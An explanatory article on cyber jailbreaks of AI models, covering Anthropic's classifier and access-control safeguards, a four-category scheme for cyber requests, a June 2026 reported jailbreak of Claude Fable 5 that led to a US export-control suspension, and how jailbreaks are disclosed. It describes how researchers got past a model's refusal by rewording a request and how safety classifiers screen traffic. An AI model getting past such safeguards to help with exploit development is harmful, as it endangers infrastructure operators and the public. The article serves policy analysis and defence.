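# Jailbreaks that expose vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure: how they are handled, and why a provider may restrict every user

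## What a cyber jailbreak is and how providers try to stop one

Some AI models can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. Providers, the companies that offer these models, block uses they consider dangerous. A jailbreak, which some sources call a "bypass", is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A cyber jailbreak gets a model to help with hacking. The potential harm is greatest when that help concerns critical infrastructure, which means systems such as power, water, telecoms and payments whose failure would endanger the public or the economy.

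Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, a body of AI developers that includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has published a plan for extreme risks that covers advanced cyber threats, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Much of the public detail about the blocks themselves comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 9 June 2026 it released a single underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations. Three days later Anthropic suspended both for every user, under a US government order that followed a reported jailbreak. After access was restored, Anthropic published a long list of what Fable 5's safeguards should and should not stop.

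### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses it. A vulnerability can be hard to turn into an exploit. Many flaws do no more than crash a program, and getting from a crash to control of the machine takes further skilled work.

Test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show that models that are about equally good at finding flaws can differ widely in their ability to exploit them. In one test, models searched fully patched open-source programs for flaws, without hints, and then tried to exploit what they found. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and the less powerful Claude Opus 5 found something in 78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4% of trials. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and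 4 for Opus 5. A second test started from known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 98.0%. Anthropic ran these tests with the models' safeguards off, and the Firefox test also left out some of the browser's own defences, so the figures measure the models' skill rather than their chances of breaking into somebody's computer.

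Defenders need to find vulnerabilities every day, because they can't fix flaws they haven't noticed. Developers scan their own code, fix the flaws they find and privately warn other companies about flaws in their products. The Government of Alberta has used Claude since 2025 to find and fix vulnerabilities in its systems, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Attackers benefit too, because a public report or a security patch can show them what to target. Anthropic nonetheless shares the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. It therefore allows much of the work of finding flaws but blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

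### The layers of protection

As a first safeguard, developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. This training is limited because the model has little beyond the conversation to go on, and users can lie. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

The next defence is safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. On Fable 5.1 they work in two stages. First, a probe checks the numerical activity inside the model as it processes text. This takes little computation, so the probe screens all traffic and passes on anything that appears to concern cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchange, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Anthropic modelled this on an earlier design whose second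 stage screens both sides of the conversation, which makes jailbreak attempts easier to recognise. The earlier design adds about 1% to the computation needed, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

When a request to Fable is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually gives a weaker answer, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported in its launch post for Fable 5 that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback.

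Access controls distinguish between users rather than requests. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to find weak points in its systems by attacking them, may type exactly what a criminal would. Trusted access therefore gives a less restricted model only to people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos on this basis, and the November 2026 versions keep that split, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

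The last layer acts after the model has answered. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength to be kept for 30 days, partly so that its staff can detect attacks spread over many requests. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation, although triggering a block does not by itself count as one. These measures come too late to stop the first harmful answer, but they make a jailbreak hard to use for long.

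### The safety margin, and how far a jailbreak reaches past it

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to look for security flaws in a function she wrote, and another user asks for a chain of exploits that would take over a stranger's server. Only the second request is clearly dangerous, and that user has reason to make it resemble the first. A classifier that blocked only plainly harmful requests would let a well-disguised one through.

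Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so the programmer's review may well be blocked and passed to Opus 4.8. That would be a false positive, a harmless request that the classifier blocks. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected this to frustrate users but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

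The same classifier applies to everyone who uses the model, so a wider margin is already a mild provider-wide restriction. "Provider-wide" here means all users of a model, not all of a provider's models. Safeguards differ between models from the same company. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described blocks for those two model families only, and the June suspension closed only two Claude models.

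Jailbreaks can also be sorted by how far they reach into or beyond the margin. A minor one unblocks only requests inside the margin, such as the programmer's blocked review. An attacker who used the same trick would get help that is very unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic, assessing its own product, placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June 2026 in this group, including the one behind the suspension.

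A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour and little else. Anthropic rates most of these as low to moderate in severity, because an attack usually takes several steps and the jailbreak helps with only one of them. This reasoning holds for a novice who needs help throughout, but less well for a skilled team that needs help with only one step. Anthropic acknowledges that a single severe output can require a response, however narrow the technique.

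A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic defined the term more strictly, as anything that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. By then, an outside bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses, had produced none in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in brief initial testing. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, a contracted testing firm, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding one. A well-funded attacker could put in far more effort than these testers did. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible, and aims to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to develop that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

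### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic divided cybersecurity work on Fable 5 into four categories, which determine what the classifiers should block. Infrastructure appears by name mainly in the upper two.

| Category | Intended treatment on Fable 5 | Examples | Infrastructure named in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Block all of it | Ransomware, data-wiping programs, other malware | Manipulating power, water, oil and gas, transport or medical devices; attacks on the internet's backbone |
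| High-risk dual use | Block until better controls can limit access to known good users | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Security assessments of industrial control systems, telecom cores and financial infrastructure |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as safety margin | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | None |
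| Benign | Allow; a block is probably a false positive | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response | None |

Dual-use skills are useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic concedes that all security skills are dual-use to some degree, and that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. It prohibits them because they help attackers far more than defenders, or because the possible harm is so great. The high-risk category depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission.

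Work on a water company's systems can be benign, high-risk or prohibited. An engineer there who configures a firewall or reads security logs is doing benign work. A consultant whom the company hires to probe its industrial control system, the computers and controllers that run the pumps and valves, is doing high-risk work, and Fable 5's classifiers should block it even if the consultant has a contract. Sabotaging the water treatment process by digital means is prohibited. Of these three cases, the consultant's is the one where blocking does harm, because it stops a test meant to protect the plant. The same categories apply to telecom cores, the central systems that connect calls and messages, and to the systems that carry and settle payments between banks.

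The list sorts requests mostly by activity, and its entries on finding flaws don't depend on where the software runs. A power company and a games studio may use the same open-source component. Finding a flaw in that component counts as low-risk if other models or tools could also find it, and high-risk otherwise. A jailbreak can therefore expose a vulnerability that matters to a power company without falling under any entry that mentions power. The same work moves from the high-risk category to the low-risk one once other widely available models can do it.

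### Changes since July 2026

Anthropic warned in July that the classifiers might change, and they had changed by September. The four categories stayed the same, but with Fable 5.1 Anthropic began to allow every user to search for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable text that programmers write. It continued to block the same searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that programmers produce from source code. This roughly separates defenders from attackers, because defenders usually have the source code of their own products and attackers often do not. It also blocks some innocent people, such as a researcher who has a legitimate reason to examine a binary.

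The number of blocks has also fallen. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users saw roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, though its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

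The larger change for infrastructure came on 6 October, when Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced its single level of trusted access with three. The highest, Specialized Access, covers authorised attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It is open only to organisations, with up to 25 users each, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company for this tier, and most operators belong in the lowest one, which covers defensive work. The programme applies to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not to Fable, so the water company's consultant would still need to use a different model.

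Physical-world damage, denial-of-service attacks and extortion remain banned in every tier. The programme's list of bans is shorter than July's prohibited category, and Anthropic presents it as examples. The list does not make clear whether an approved team may practise some techniques in the July category, such as evading security software.

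## How one reported jailbreak closed two models to every user in June 2026

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night its customers could use neither. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified US officials of the release several times and that they did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported. The government's framework did not require approval. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show officials a model up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026).

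On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had money at stake in the model's success. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

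Reports leave unclear whether Amazon or the government started the conversation. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Both accounts could be true. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

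Officials spent hours on calls on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The people on the calls included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to a Politico report summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. The models were still running when the deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence for any foreign national's access, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

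### What Amazon's researchers reported

Amazon has not published the report. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back on sale, and from one outside expert Anthropic showed it to.

On the night of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. That makes the finding somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested, because Anthropic tries to block exploit development more strictly than the search for flaws. The company still considered the jailbreak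 minor and said that weaker models could produce the same code.

The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, reports that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they openly asked for a security review but complied with a differently worded request. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and does not accept that it was a bypass.

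Her test scripts and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may be the same thing. One way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop, so the same script can also prove that the unpatched program is vulnerable.

Press reports were more alarming. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing based on that public reporting, describes a bypass that unlocked capabilities such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits for them. The planted flaws could explain part of the difference, but nobody can confirm that without the report. Those flaws would have been new to the model even though no real product contained them.

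Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says any of the flaws concerned critical infrastructure. Anthropic describes flaws in a codebase, and Moussouris describes open-source and purpose-written code. On this evidence, the jailbreak exposed no weakness in any particular power grid, water plant, telecoms network or payment system. Some infrastructure operators may use the open-source programs Amazon tested, but neither account names them. An attacker could also have looked up the flaws in those programs without Fable 5. The officials who defended the order based their argument on what the underlying model could do, and did not identify any infrastructure that the report had put at risk.

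Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, also publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. That claim is separate from Amazon's report. When officials explained the order, they referred to a finding by another company.

### Why an order about foreign nationals shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. It did not directly tell the company to switch the models off for Americans. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance and set no end date. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and News Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

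In US export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The term also covers organisations incorporated abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Chicago reads controlled technical plans at her desk, the law treats her employer as having sent them to Canada. Commerce applied the same rule to the use of Fable 5 by foreign persons in the United States.

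Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It already blocked access from China and could in principle have blocked every other country except the United States, but the engineer in Chicago would still have had access. A network or billing address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship or immigration status. To exclude her and keep her American colleagues, Anthropic would have had to check each person's documents, including those of every employee who used a shared business account.

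The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and no time to build one, because the order took effect immediately. Any foreign user it missed could have put the company in breach, so closing both models to everyone was the only way to be sure of complying that night.

The order affected Mythos 5 in the same way, even though only a small group of trusted organisations used it. Anthropic had checked the organisations, but the licence rule applied to individuals, and their staff could include foreign nationals. Commerce evidently came to see this as a problem, because the exemption it granted two weeks later explicitly included the foreign employees of approved organisations.

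The bar also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### The legal basis

Commerce used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letters also involve fewer officials than an ordinary licence decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that other departments had not conducted a review and that the law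 did not require one.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces, allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters reported that Lutnick warned of that risk in the letter. But Bloomberg found that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that Lutnick did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

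The order also applied worldwide, although the military intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries. Mayer Brown said that imposing such a requirement on these grounds, regardless of country or use, was unprecedented. The firm did accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

A harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. When a customer asks a question, the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy of it, stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have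 been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

Two arguments could help Commerce. The first is that outsiders can partly copy a model through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers can sometimes work out a finished program's source code from the program itself, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes finished programs. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing a finished program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

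The other argument concerns the models' answers rather than the models themselves. Export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks this arguably covers output that would help with a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models and named no category of answer. Rozenshtein adds that, on this theory, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not be relied on to stop the dangerous answers. So the strength of the legal case depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was.

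Legion LegalTech, a US company that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the practical need for an injunction.

### The dispute over whether the order was justified

Commerce gave no official public explanation for the order in the first week, as Representative Liccardo's office (2026) noted when House members wrote to the department on 18 June. The government's case came from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser and still co-chaired a presidential advisory council.

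Sacks mainly argued that Fable is "Mythos with guardrails" (quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*, 2026), so if the guardrails fail, people who should never have had Mythos get its hacking abilities. He also wrote, in remarks carried by New Kerala (2026), that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so the company could hardly dismiss a jailbreak of it as minor. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks said the government wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

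An administration official gave a different condition in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A patch from Anthropic would meet Sacks's condition but not this one. Sacks was describing a faulty safeguard, while the official seemed more worried that a model this capable was available before the government was ready for it. That worry fits another official's remark to Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

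According to Financial Express, Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of having already used Amazon's jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. Good evidence of such use would have strengthened the case for acting quickly, however significant the flaws in Amazon's report were, but none has come out.

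Kessler's testimony in July was the clearest on-the-record account from the department that imposed the controls. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had warned the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department has not published an evaluation from before 12 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers later tested both the original and the updated safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's testers rated Fable 5's original safeguards more highly than the order implied.

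Anthropic objected that on 12 June the government had given it only a verbal description of one narrow jailbreak, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak leading to a harmful result. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nearly every new release in the industry would stop, because every provider's safeguards have such gaps. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so under a statute and through a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

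The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had acted reasonably on the Friday. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic says nobody had explained the threat. Both accounts are consistent with Anthropic thinking the finding was trivial and officials thinking its confidence was reckless.

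The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. Fortune (2026) and Reuters reported that the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner said this hostility and the administration's willingness to weaken other export controls raised questions about its motive. This is a reason to scrutinize the government's case, but it doesn't show that the security concern was invented.

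Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour in Amazon's report without making the model worse at fixing bugs, and that attackers would soon have comparable foreign and open-weight models beyond the reach of US export law. A similar problem arose in 2013, when a group of countries that coordinate their export controls agreed to restrict "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they also covered people reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Moussouris served on the US technical team that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

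More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the restrictions. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is little evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was, though it is good evidence that defenders valued the models.

The government also had outside defenders, whose arguments did not depend on the details of the jailbreak. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless) sets out an export lawyer's case for a fast, sweeping stop. On this view, officials who believe that a jailbreak could give foreign users dangerous cyber capabilities should halt access first and settle the technical merits afterwards, because they cannot take back what has already leaked. A commentator in Lawfare thought Anthropic's precautions at launch were sound but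 faulted it for dismissing officials' concerns when they raised them.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on how bad this jailbreak was. The one outside reader of the report agrees with the company, and nobody has published anything from the report that contradicts them. Loveless's argument still stands, because it concerns what officials should do before they know how bad a jailbreak is. But a precautionary stop is easier to defend when officials explain their concern and set a date for reviewing the stop, and Lutnick's letter had no end date.

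### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff talked to officials almost daily after the order and met them at Commerce on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the talks had made "significant progress". After assessing the risk of diversion, Commerce allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed.

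The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the concern is who uses a model. Commerce could check a list of organisations, while Fable 5 had been open to anyone who signed up, and its return depended on how well its safeguards worked.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and on 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. The controls had lasted 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to actively look for and address security risks, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick described the outcome in more political terms in public, saying that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned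 to users worldwide on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to the approved US organisations and was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

### Other powers to restrict a model

After the suspension, the voluntary scheme in the June executive order looked less voluntary. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said the government had asked it to start with a small group. Officials had therefore got a second developer to limit a release, apparently without a licence order. CEPA, a think tank, concluded that the controls on Anthropic had turned voluntary review into required oversight.

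A congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the path in the executive order. He also called the June restrictions a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). In an August letter to the administration, senators were still complaining about process and transparency (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

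The US government has other legal tools, though each has limits. BIS could add a category for models to its public control list, as Mayer Brown suggested, so that every developer would know in advance what concerns the government. The Treasury could try using its sanctions powers, which already restrict some cloud services to Russia. But those powers exempt "informational materials", and according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, they are an even weaker basis than export law for what happened in June.

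The European Commission has had a more explicit power since 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk in the EU if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities and the capacity to interfere with critical infrastructure among the possible sources of systemic risk. A jailbreak like Amazon's could therefore prompt an evaluation, but the Act does not make a restriction automatic.

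The procedure gives a provider more chances to respond than Anthropic had on 12 June. Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The AI Office can skip the dialogue, so the Act does not guarantee a slow or cooperative process. A company that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

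A European restriction would apply to the EU market regardless of users' nationality, so a provider could probably comply by blocking access by location. Users in Chicago, including the Canadian engineer, would keep the model.

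## Reporting a jailbreak and passing on the vulnerabilities it exposed

A report of a cyber jailbreak can describe two flaws that different people have to fix. Only the AI provider can fix the jailbreak, because it controls the model's safeguards. If the model has also found a vulnerability in a water company's pump controller, the controller's maker has to write a patch, and every water company that owns one has to install it. Blocking the jailbreak doesn't fix the controller, and until the jailbreak is blocked, attackers can use it on other products even if the controller has been patched.

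Amazon's report in June raised only the first problem, because its researchers had used publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. Someone who uncovers a real, previously unknown flaw has to send reports to both the maker and the provider, and should give each only what it needs. The maker can write a patch without seeing the prompts. The provider needs to see what its model produced, but every extra copy of a working exploit for an unpatched controller increases the risk of theft.

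### Getting the jailbreak to the provider

A provider can do little about a jailbreak until its staff can reproduce it, so the finder should send the model's name and version, the date, the full exchange and the number of attempts it took. Anthropic runs an ordinary bug bounty for flaws in its own software. Under the May 2026 rules, it won't pay for a report that its staff cannot reproduce, and it may close AI-written reports that nobody has checked. For a jailbreak, it also helps to state whether weaker models give the same answer and whether the technique is already circulating, because Anthropic considers both when it rates severity.

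After the June suspension, Anthropic set up a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports from outside researchers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out stricter terms for biological jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares these channels with those of other providers. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

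| Channel | Who can report | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment and no non-disclosure agreement. The finder agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected providers |
| Anthropic: universal biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000. A non-disclosure agreement bars publication without consent, even after a fix |
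| OpenAI: jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | A bounty, under a non-disclosure agreement that covers prompts, answers and findings |
| Google: feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Any user | No acknowledgement of feedback, and no guarantee that anyone will act on a complaint |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe no OpenAI channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, although they report that a universal jailbreak has already got the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model to help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical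 weapon, and received only an automated reply.

A technique may also work on several companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when some of those companies have no suitable channel for reports.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its ordinary bounty program within three business days, so a report sent on a Friday evening might wait until Wednesday. That would be too slow if someone were already using the jailbreak against a bank. In June Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock. It also promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but it set no deadline for confirming one.

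### Protecting the person who reports

Anyone who probes a model for harmful answers breaks its provider's usage rules and could lose their account. They may also worry about a lawsuit. In its ordinary bug bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. The promise doesn't mention account bans, and the bounty excludes jailbreaks.

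People in the biological programme get free access to a version of the model for authorised testing, which should make a ban less likely if they follow the rules. When Anthropic announced the cyber programme, it didn't say whether participants would get either protection. A careful finder would ask about this, and would stop testing once they had enough evidence to show the problem.

A promise from a provider such as Anthropic doesn't bind anyone else, so if the finder tries a new exploit on a working water plant, the plant's owner can still go to the police. Researchers can avoid that risk by testing on equipment they own.

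### The case for changing jailbreak disclosure

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the present system leaves many finders to choose between signing an agreement that may silence them indefinitely and publishing the jailbreak on social media, where criminals can copy it. Both authors accept that a provider needs time to fix the problem before the details become public. They object to agreements that continue after the fix, keep the finding from governments and leave it unclear whether the finder may warn a second provider.

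They also object to providers grading reports about their own products. A company that has advertised how well its model resists attack has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. When Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor in June, officials had no independent grade to check that against.

Fear of lawsuits might also discourage providers from responding to reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a developer's written record of a risk could later help people who sue the developer prove negligence. This is a plausible motive for ignoring a report, but they don't show that any provider has ignored one for that reason. SpaceXAI could equally have sent its automated reply because its safety team was understaffed.

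Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience in June supports them on individual techniques, since the company trained a classifier against Amazon's technique within weeks, though this increased false positives. Google has a better case if it means making models resistant to jailbreaks in general, which nobody has managed. But a provider that can't fix a jailbreak quickly can still watch for people using it once someone has reported it.

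Barton-Cooper and Gleave want providers to make four changes now:

- Non-disclosure agreements should protect harmful answers and full prompts, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders should also be free to tell governments and other affected providers.
- Providers should publish the scale they use to grade jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
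- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover cyber as well as weapons.
- Providers should regularly share data on jailbreaks and fixes. The Frontier Model Forum has already brokered an agreement for this among its members.

In the longer term, they propose an independent body that would receive reports, grade them, and notify all affected providers and the relevant government agencies at the same time. It would help finders publish after an agreed period of secrecy. Participating providers would pay the rewards, and the body would publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long fixes take.

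Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on providers choosing to take part.

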